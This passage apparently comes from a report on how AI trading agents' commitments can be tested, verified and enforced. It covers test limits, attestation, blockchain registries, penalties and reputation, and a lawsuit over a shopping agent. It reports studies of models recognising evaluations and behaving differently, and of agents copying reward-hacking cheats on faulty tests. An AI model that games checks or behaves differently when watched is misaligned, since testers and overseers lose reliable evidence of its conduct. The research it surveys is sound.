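The mathematician Edward Moore showed in 1956 that no finite experiment can identify a machine if nothing limits how many internal states it may have. For any series of tests, somebody could build a machine with more states that gives the same answers during the tests and behaves differently afterwards. EBook's agent, for instance, could count its orders, fill the first hundred correctly, and then keep the money for the next order without filling it. A tester who stopped at a hundred orders would not detect this.

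In *Black Box Checking*, Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis (1999) studied what a tester can establish about a machine given some knowledge of it. They assume that the tester knows every possible input and an upper limit on the number of states, and can reset the machine to its starting state at any time. They also assume that the machine is deterministic, so the same input in the same state always has the same effect.

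Alice would struggle to meet any of these conditions. She doesn't know how many states EBook's agent has, and she can't erase its memory between orders. If the agent accepts free text, she can't list all its inputs. If it runs on a language model, it may also give different responses to the same message.

Testing can take too long even when all the conditions hold. A combination lock automaton, for example, moves one step forward when it receives the right input and goes back to the start when it receives a wrong one. It accepts every input until the combination is complete, so an outsider gets no sign of being close. It then reaches a final state in which it accepts nothing more.

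If a machine of this kind has n states and accepts p different inputs, its combination has n − 1 inputs, and there are pⁿ⁻¹ possible combinations. Peled and colleagues prove that a tester who sends fewer than pⁿ⁻¹ inputs must miss at least one combination, even if the combinations overlap. Suppose EBook's agent accepts 10 types of message and stops working after a particular combination of six. There are 10⁶ possible combinations, so the tester must send at least a million messages, which takes nearly 12 days at one message a second. Testing every 12-message combination at that rate would take more than 30,000 years.

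Someone who knows the combination can demonstrate the fault by sending six messages, then a few more to confirm that the agent has stopped. A tip from a former employee or a look at the source code could therefore save a tester a great deal of work.

The combination lock is a worst case. An ordinary fault often appears after any of many different inputs. Peled and colleagues also looked for methods that find errors before a search is complete. But a builder who wants to hide a behaviour can choose the worst case.

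### What 300 clean runs show

A tester can estimate how often an agent misbehaves without trying every case. Suppose EBook's agent violates a commitment in a fraction q of its runs, and the runs are independent. The chance that n runs contain no violation is (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is 1%, the chance for 300 runs is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%.

A tester who sees no violations in n runs can say with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below about 3/n. This limit is about 1% for 300 runs and 0.1% for 3,000.

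A tester can do this calculation without knowing how the agent works or how many states it has, but the tests must resemble actual use. If the tester buys only cheap paperbacks, the result doesn't apply to a $5,000 first edition, for which EBook would have more to gain by cheating. The agent must also stay the same, and EBook may replace it the day after the test.

A low average violation rate can still hide serious problems. If EBook makes 100,000 sales a year, a rate just under 1% allows almost 1,000 violations, and all of them could affect its most expensive orders. Testing each kind of order separately would reveal more, but each kind would need its own 300 runs.

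### Agents that recognise tests

The calculation also fails if an agent can tell that it is being tested and behaves differently. An agent could detect a test by looking for the message identifiers that a conformance suite uses. Language models can often detect one without such a clear signal.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could distinguish tests from real use. They collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real conversations and coding sessions. After each transcript, they asked a model questions about whether the transcript came from a test, and combined the answers into a score.

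The results are AUROC values, which here means the chance that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real transcript. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect recognition would give 1. The models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest model did best.

Differences between the two sets of transcripts may explain part of this. The tests were mainly short questions and answers, while the real transcripts included a larger share of long coding sessions. A real transcript's score also depended on the writing style of the model that produced it, and Li and colleagues partly corrected for this. None of the material involved two companies' agents trading with each other, so the figures don't show how easily EBook's agent would recognise a trial order.

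The study also measures whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they think about it unprompted or act on it. Li and colleagues cite some evidence on those points. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoning about being evaluated in up to a third of the runs in which it schemed.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers altered the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suppress its tendency to mention that it was being tested, then put it in situations designed to tempt it into misbehaving. In some cases, it became more likely to misbehave. This suggests that the model had been behaving better because it recognised the test, although changing a model's internal activity can have other effects too.

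Testers can't rely on a model to say when it suspects a test. In its experiments, the same paper found that models very rarely mentioned being tested. It treats this as a lower limit on how often they recognised a test, because a model may recognise one without writing so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) instead examined the internal activity of six models, and in each one a simple classifier could use that activity to separate test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess whether a leading model was misaligned, because the model referred to being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

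An agent that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Li and colleagues point out that a model may also behave badly in a test because it realises that its actions have no real consequences. The 300 clean runs therefore put an upper limit on the violation rate only in situations that the agent treats as tests, and the rate in real use could be higher or lower.

Alice could reduce the problem by buying books with her own money, like a mystery shopper, through accounts that nobody connects with testing. Venkatraman and Singh's method goes further by checking every real purchase, so it needs no separate test. However, Alice discovers a violation only after it has happened, and an agent may still behave worse where it can tell that nobody will be able to check.

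### Signed messages and attested programs

EBook could also let outsiders verify certain facts about its agent while keeping the rest secret. The simplest way is to sign each message with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can verify that the holder of the private key signed the message and that nobody has changed it since. If EBook signs an offer of $12, Alice can show the offer to an arbitrator, and EBook can't plausibly deny having made it unless somebody stole its key.

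A signature doesn't show which program wrote the message. An ordinary web certificate connects a key to a domain name, but *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that it doesn't identify who built an agent or what code it runs. EBook can replace its agent and keep using the same key.

Hardware attestation can identify the program. Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, whose contents the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or change. The processor computes a fingerprint of the program loaded there and signs it with a key from the manufacturer. Alice's agent can compare this fingerprint with that of a program an auditor has examined. If they match, she knows EBook is running the audited program, provided the manufacturer is trustworthy and nobody has broken the hardware's protection.

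Showing that a certain program ran doesn't show that it behaves well. Confidence in its behavior depends on what the auditor was able to learn about it. For a large language model, the fingerprint can cover billions of parameters, but nobody can work out from them how the model will treat every customer. The program may also receive false information from outside the protected area, such as an outdated stock record.

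Attestation is more useful for short, ordinary code. It could show Alice, for example, that EBook's code for blocking unconfirmed messages about stock is in place, as long as all of the agent's messages must pass through that code. It could also keep test results valid for longer, because customers could confirm that EBook was still using the version the testers examined.

### Proofs that keep the program secret

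A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. EBook could publish a fingerprint of its pricing program and attach a proof to each offer. The proof would show that the program with that fingerprint calculated the $12 price from certain inputs. Alice could check this without seeing the program or the lowest price EBook would accept.

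The proof shows that EBook did the calculation correctly, but not that the inputs were true or the pricing rule was fair. The proof would still be valid if the program charged more to customers who seemed to be in a hurry.

EBook could instead prove a statement about fairness, for example that it offered the same price to every customer on its list that day. This would be more useful to Alice than a proof that a particular program ran, although EBook could leave some customers off the list. Producing a proof also takes far more computation than running the program, so the method is hardest to apply to large language models.

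### The ERC-8004 validation registry

ERC-8004 is a draft standard for recording information about agents on Ethereum, a public blockchain. It defines one registry for identities, another for customers' feedback and a third for independent checks of an agent's work. Ethereum's *ERC 8004* gives several examples of who might perform these checks:

- validators who put up money and repeat the agent's work
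- programs that verify zero-knowledge proofs about machine-learning models
- services that report attestations from trusted hardware
- judges whom the parties trust.

An entry in the validation registry proves that a particular validator recorded a particular verdict. The blockchain makes the entry hard to alter, but the verdict may still be wrong. The Ethereum standard defines only the interface, not the method of checking. Kang and Diponegoro describe the entries as judgements that each validator makes alone.

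Alice would therefore have to find out what the validator did. A validator can repeat a calculation and compare the results, but repeating EBook's work on her order would mean buying another book, and that wouldn't show whether the first one arrived. She would also need to check whether the agent had changed owners. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that the identity registry represents each agent as a token that its owner can transfer, so a favourable verdict may date from when somebody else ran the agent.

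For now, she would probably find no verdict. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) left out the validation registry in April because it contained too little to be useful. In July, *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cited research showing that many registered agents were only placeholders and that a small group of agents accounted for most of the detailed evidence.

### InterSAGE

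InterSAGE is a proposal to add identity and accountability to protocols such as A2A and MCP. It would give each agent an identity card with separate signatures for its developer, its code package, its operator and the setting it runs in. An attacker who took over EBook's servers could not then pass off a different code package as the approved one, because they couldn't produce the signature for it.

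The design also changes how agents advertise their skills. The distributor of each skill signs a credential that only one agent can use, which replaces EBook's own description of its agent. Alice could verify that a distributor had issued EBook's agent with a skill for ordering books, but the signature wouldn't show that the skill works well. Zou and colleagues cite Cisco's finding that 26% of the agent skills it analysed had security vulnerabilities. A distributor could sign a skill without noticing such a flaw.

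Permissions pass from the developer to the operator to the running agent, and each stage can reduce them but not add to them. If the developer allows an agent to spend at most $100 per order, EBook can lower the limit to $50 but can't raise it to $200. Alice could therefore verify what the agent has permission to do, but an agent can break many commitments without exceeding its permissions. For example, it might need no special permission to keep her $12 and send nothing.

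InterSAGE also keeps a signed record of an agent's actions. Each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before it, so if anyone changes or removes an earlier entry, the fingerprints no longer match. This would help Alice in a dispute, because EBook couldn't alter its record undetected after she complained.

Zou and colleagues present InterSAGE as a design and leave detailed proofs, performance measurements and experience of using it to later papers. The record relies on the kernel, a protected part of the operating system, to log each action and guard the signing key. But EBook runs the machine, so Alice would need evidence that it hadn't modified the kernel, and she would probably have to fall back on hardware attestation to get it.

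## Why an agent with its own motives would comply

Suppose the book has reached Alice, and both agents agree that she owes $12 by 15 May. EBook can see whether the money arrives, and it has her signed acceptance to show an arbitrator. Alice's agent can still refuse to pay, and if it does, Alice will have both the book and the $12.

None of the four views gives an agent a reason to pay. Arcol's rules required agents to be truthful and helpful, but a rule can't make them so. A commitment gives EBook grounds for complaint, and A2A gives an agent a standard way to turn down a job. Whoever runs a marketplace has to add something else, such as software that makes violations impossible, an arbitrator who punishes them, or terms of trade that make compliance more profitable than cheating.

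### Software that blocks forbidden moves

An electronic institution is an organisation, such as a marketplace, that enforces its rules through software placed between the agents. Pablo Noriega, Carles Sierra and colleagues developed the idea from the late 1990s, starting with a fish auction. An outside agent sends its messages through a governor, a program belonging to the institution that passes on only the messages the rules allow at that point. For example, the governor blocks a bid made after the auction has closed.

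An institution for selling books might work like this:

1. Alice's agent accepts EBook's offer and deposits $12 with the institution.
2. The governor passes the order to EBook only after the deposit arrives.
3. EBook ships the book, and the courier confirms delivery.
4. The institution pays EBook.

The deposit is necessary because software can stop an agent from doing something but can't make it act. An agent that fails to pay sends no message for the governor to block, so the institution collects the money before Alice receives the book. This works only if the debtor can hand something over early, so it wouldn't work for EBook, which can't deposit a book that its supplier hasn't sent yet.

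Prevention is most attractive when a violation would do irreparable damage. It also works between strangers who will never meet again, and it doesn't depend on what an agent wants or how much it has to lose. *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (Kampik, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) describes a vaccination centre where a robotic arm releases vaccines from a cold store only if the request satisfies the centre's policies. A fine for taking vaccines without permission would protect them far less well.

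However, an institution controls only what passes through it. If EBook ships the wrong book, the courier still confirms delivery and the institution still pays. Both parties must also accept the same operator, which is reasonable on a large marketplace but less so for two companies that meet on the open web. Kampik and colleagues consider central control over all agents on the web impossible.

### Norms that agents may break at a price

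The alternative is a norm that agents can break, with a consequence if they do. Its main advantage is that agents can depart from a rule in cases its authors did not foresee. The physician who treated a patient before the insurer's approval arrived could not have done so if software had blocked the treatment. The vaccination centre could face a similar problem if a patient doesn't turn up. Its doses spoil soon after thawing, so giving the dose to somebody who isn't yet eligible may be better than throwing it away.

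Setting a price for breaking a commitment can also leave both parties better off than strict obedience would. Suppose EBook has promised Alice its last copy of a book for $12, but a student who needs it for an exam offers $40. EBook may cancel Alice's order if it pays her $5. She can buy another copy elsewhere for $14, so she spends $9 overall instead of $12. EBook keeps $35 instead of $12. Software that blocked the cancellation would have prevented an exchange that benefited Alice, EBook, and the student.

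The drawback of a financial penalty is that it comes after the harm, and somebody has to establish what happened and collect the money. If the penalty is too low, agents will treat it as a fee and break the norm whenever that is profitable.

Blocking works best for violations that software can reliably recognise and that nobody could undo afterwards. Penalties are better for obligations, for rules with many exceptions, and for conduct outside the institution's software. A book marketplace could reasonably hold Alice's deposit and fine EBook for sending the wrong book.

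### How large the penalty must be

Alice gains $12 by not paying. Let p be the chance that she receives a penalty and F its size in dollars. Her expected loss is p × F, so paying is the better choice if

p × F > 12, or F > 12 / p.

If p is 60%, the penalty must exceed 12 / 0.6 = $20. At exactly $20, she would expect to lose as much as she gained.

| Chance of a penalty | The penalty must exceed |
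|---|---|
| 90% | $13.33 |
| 60% | $20 |
| 30% | $40 |
| 10% | $120 |

EBook will certainly notice that the money hasn't arrived, so the 60% chance of detection is the chance that EBook complains, proves its case and gets the penalty enforced. Better evidence raises that chance, which allows smaller penalties.

Alice must stand to lose more than $20 in total, so if the arbitrator also makes her pay the original $12, the fine needs to exceed only $8.

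The penalty, F, must be larger if the arbitrator makes mistakes. Suppose it also penalises 10% of customers who did pay. A customer who pays then loses $12 + 0.1F on average, while one who doesn't loses 0.6F. Paying is cheaper only if F exceeds $24.

The calculation also assumes that Alice has enough money for the arbitrator to take. If the arbitrator can take only $15, her expected loss is $9, and she still gains by refusing to pay. The penalty must also fall on somebody who can influence the agent. Losing Alice's money doesn't affect a program's choices unless she or its builder has made it take such losses into account.

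### The value of the next purchase

EBook may not need an arbitrator if Alice is a regular customer. Suppose each book is worth $15 to her and costs $12, so she gains $3 from every purchase. If she fails to pay once, EBook never sells to her again.

Let δ be the weight that Alice gives each round of trade relative to the one before it. If δ is 0.9, a gain of $3 in the next round is worth $2.70 to her now, and the same gain a round later is worth $2.43. The future trade she would lose is worth

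3δ + 3δ² + 3δ³ + … = 3δ / (1 − δ).

She pays if this is at least the $12 that she could keep:

3δ / (1 − δ) ≥ 12, so 3δ ≥ 12 − 12δ, and δ ≥ 0.8.

| Weight on the next round | Value of future trade | Does Alice pay? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $3 | No |
| 0.7 | $7 | No |
| 0.8 | $12 | Yes, but only just |
| 0.9 | $27 | Yes |

The weight reflects both her patience and the chance of another round. If she is perfectly patient, a weight of 0.8 means an 80% chance of another purchase after each one. She can expect four more purchases on average, worth $3 each.

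This arrangement is easy to maintain, since EBook only has to remember who didn't pay. But it works only if neither party knows which purchase will be the last. If both know that the tenth is the last, Alice has no reason to pay for it, so EBook won't ship it on credit. She then loses nothing by not paying for the ninth, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier purchase.

The incentive to pay also fails if one order is much larger than the rest. If Alice owes $5,000 for a first edition while future trade is still worth $3 a round, she pays only if her discount factor δ is at least 5,000 / 5,003, or about 0.9994.

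### Where reputation fails

Reputation makes cheating more expensive because other traders learn of it. Suppose Alice buys from four booksellers and gains $3 a round from each. If all four stop dealing with her after one unpaid bill, she loses $12 a round, so she now pays if δ is at least 0.5.

This threat doesn't work if new identities are cheap. If a new account costs $1, Alice can keep the $12 and return under a new name. Booksellers then have reason to distrust every newcomer, and may demand payment in advance from all of them, including the honest ones.

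A deposit that Alice forfeits if she cheats makes an identity more expensive to abandon. If she could leave only one $12 book unpaid, the deposit should exceed $12. But if she can order from five sellers before any of them reports her, she can gain $60, so the deposit has to exceed $60. Linking her account to a bank or a legal name would also make it harder to start again, but it would reduce her privacy somewhat.

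Reputation can mislead in other ways. A seller can use several identities to praise itself, and a good record may date from before the agent's owner or program changed.

### Language models that bargain

These calculations assume that an agent works out which choice benefits it most. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) tests whether language models do this, using negotiations with a known best possible result. The paper also points out that neither A2A nor MCP ensures that a deal is efficient or hard to manipulate.

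In the main task, two agents divide 100 units each of goods A and B. The first agent gets 2 points per unit of A and 1 per unit of B, and the second gets the reverse. An even split looks fair but is only 75% efficient, because it gives them 300 points in total and they would get 400 if each took all of the good it prefers.

The agents negotiated under three conditions. In the first, they talked freely. In the second, they had to use a fixed set of offers, acceptances and rejections, which the researchers designed to fit inside A2A messages. In the third, a program also checked each message before delivery and returned any that broke the rules to the sender. This program works much like a governor in an electronic institution.

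Each condition had 30 trials with Llama 3.1 8B and 30 with Llama 4 Scout 17B. The efficiency figures below cover only negotiations that ended in a recorded deal, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Condition | Deals, Llama 3.1 | Efficiency, Llama 3.1 | Deals, Llama 4 | Efficiency, Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free conversation | 90% | 75.3% (10.2) | 93.3% | 76.1% (9.3) |
| Fixed messages | 100% | 75.8% (15.2) | 100% | 83.5% (6.6) |
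| Fixed messages with a checker | 100% | 78.2% (8.3) | 100% | 82.8% (5.8) |

The fixed messages did less to produce deals than the table suggests. Albayaydh and Zhao read the three conversations in which Llama 3.1 had apparently failed to reach a deal, and found that two had ended in deals their software missed. The checker made results more consistent but barely changed average efficiency. For Llama 4, efficiency was slightly lower with the checker.

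A second task was an auction for one item. Three bidders valued it at 40, 65 and 90 points, and the highest bidder won but paid the second-highest bid. Under this rule, no bidder can do better than to bid its true value. The bidder that valued the item at 90 won all 30 auctions with each model. Llama 4's winning bid was 90 every time, but Llama 3.1's was 90 only once and otherwise ranged from 75 to 100.

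Albayaydh and Zhao conclude that the auction's incentive to bid truthfully doesn't automatically carry over to language models. This describes the bids fairly, but the incentive was weak. Llama 3.1's errors cost it nothing, because any bid from 75 to 100 wins the item at the same price against a rival who bids 65. Against a rival who bids 95, a bid of 100 would have won at a loss. It is unknown whether the model would have bid more carefully against that rival.

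In a third task, three agents had to divide jobs among themselves, and they reached agreement in one of 24 attempts. Albayaydh and Zhao attribute the low rate partly to a flaw in their setup.

Both models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and each negotiated only with a copy of itself. The agents never had to carry out their deals, so the study doesn't show whether they would have. The study's most practical finding for Alice is that two models can produce equally efficient auctions while bidding differently. If EBook changes the model behind its agent, the agent may respond differently to the same incentives, and a record of good results would not show the change.

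### Agents that copy a cheat

An agent's willingness to follow a rule can also depend on what it sees other agents do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents and six commercial models. Reward hacking means passing an automatic check by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the work properly.

Each agent received a programming problem with several visible tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. Under the instructions, agents could not write code aimed at particular tests and had to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test or report that the test was faulty, while a cheating agent wrote code that produced the expected wrong answer.

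Some agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions. An automatic system labelled any code that passed the visible tests "accepted", including cheats. The results below come from several experiments on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the task | 7% |
| A record of honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat's author | 68% |
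| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

Even without an example to follow, 33% of agents cheated in the first round when their teams began with an empty record. Vaid traced this to a sentence in their instructions stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. With an empty record, 30 of 68 single agents cheated when their instructions included this sentence, compared with 4 of 68 team agents without it.

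Vaid considers two explanations for the copying. The label may act as permission, which would explain why agents copied the same cheat more often when the record marked it as accepted. The record also shows agents how to pass a test that correct code can't pass, which would explain why many agents copied even rejected cheats. Both effects probably contribute.

The penalty in the fourth row reduced cheating but didn't stop it, which suggests that news of one punished violation may be a weak deterrent for these agents. This result doesn't directly test the $20 calculation, because the note didn't specify the size of the penalty or the chance that the next cheat would lead to one. The note also combined the penalty with the reversal, so their separate effects are unclear.

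Warnings from honest teammates worked better if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82% if the system had already accepted the cheat. Vaid recommends that systems accept work only after it passes hidden tests. The results support preventing violations over correcting them later, although the experiments did not test whether deleting a rejected cheat from the record would stop other agents from copying it.

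Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The networks used no acceptance labels, so agents could pick up the behaviour just by seeing the code. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

Testing agents singly can hide this effect. A tester who gave GPT-5.6 Luna the task alone would record a violation rate of 7% and miss its 94% rate after seeing an accepted cheat. More trials would only measure the 7% more precisely. To detect the higher rate, the tester has to vary what the agent sees. A marketplace might, for example, show a buyer's agent records in which other buyers kept their books without paying and the system marked the sales as complete.

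Models also differ. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking may depend on the setting.

There are signs of the same process outside these experiments. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a platform that automatically saved accepted proofs in a shared library, where agents looking for good techniques found fraudulent ones. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that the strength of such effects is unclear, because agents may discover each other's exploits only when they are already looking for ways to cheat. Vaid's experiments avoid this problem because the experimenter decided which agents saw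 a cheat. But those agents were teammates writing code, and agents from two companies trading with each other might behave differently.

### Rules that agents can ignore

Many rules on the web have no enforcer and no penalty for breaking them. The best known are in robots.txt, a text file in which a website's owner lists the pages that automated visitors should not visit. The convention dates from 1994, and a visitor can ignore it.

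Major search engines nevertheless follow it. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to sufficiently aligned incentives, since search engines and publishers both benefit from orderly indexing. Companies that want to collect as much data as possible often ignore the file. The paper concludes that such files can't align incentives, but can help parties coordinate when their incentives already align.

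They propose a similar file, agent-permissions.json, for agents that click buttons and fill in forms. It can contain three kinds of instruction:

- rules for parts of a page, such as a limit of ten clicks an hour on the "Post" button, or a requirement to ask a person before following a link;
- guidelines in ordinary language, such as adding "_bot" to the name of any account that an agent creates; and
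- addresses of other ways to use the site, such as an MCP server or an A2A agent.

EBook could use a manifest to let agents check its stock freely but require a customer's approval before they pay. Many sites now block all agents because they can't tell useful ones from harmful ones. With a manifest, a site could admit agents that follow its rules and concentrate on blocking the others.

Continued access would then reward compliance, as repeat trade does. But this works only if the site can detect agents that break the rules, because an agent that passes for a human customer keeps its access whether or not it complies. Marro and colleagues also accept that the proposal won't suit some sites, especially those that earn money from human attention, for example through advertising.

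### Amazon v. Perplexity

A dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity tests whether the law can make a shopping agent obey a site's rules. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon sued in November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026), Amazon accused Perplexity of computer fraud for not disclosing when Comet was shopping for somebody and for refusing to stop when asked. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) reports that Amazon also alleged a breach of its terms of service.

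In March 2026, a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of Amazon accounts. The Ninth Circuit suspended the order before it took effect and overturned it on 4 August.

The decision depended on who had accessed Amazon's computers. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that Comet runs on the user's own computer and loads Amazon's pages like any other browser. Its assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. The judges held that the federal anti-hacking law applies to persons and that the assistant is a tool, so the user had accessed Amazon with the assistant's help. Amazon's claim under California's computer crime law failed for the same reason.

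The judges also thought a ban would harm the public. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) quotes them as saying it "would impair consumer choice". The court left its decision in place on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported.

The ruling does not give shopping agents a general right to ignore a site's terms. Retail Insight Network reports that the court limited the ruling to the facts of the case and set no broader principle about agents or other kinds of liability. An agent that connects to Amazon from its developer's own servers could raise a different question. Rijo notes that Amazon can still set rules through its terms of service.

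Amazon has since turned to contract law. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The case is back in the district court, and the August ruling leaves open whether using such an agent breaches Amazon's terms.

Amazon also tries to prevent unauthorized agents from using its site. The day before it filed the complaint, it began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Customers who sent Muse to shop there saw a notice that "an unauthorized AI agent" was violating conditions that Amazon's customers had agreed to. Amazon argues that shopping agents should identify themselves and respect a shop's decision not to deal with them. It also has a commercial interest in blocking them, because agents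 bypass the personalised recommendations on its pages.

The notice relies on the customer's promise. If a court enforced that promise against Alice, she would be liable for the behaviour of a program that she didn't write and can't inspect. She could switch to another agent, but only the builder could correct the program. The builder would have little reason to do so unless customers left or sought compensation. Holding the builder liable would give it a direct incentive, but to win a claim for breach of contract, the shop would have to show that the builder, and not just Alice, had agreed to the shop's terms.
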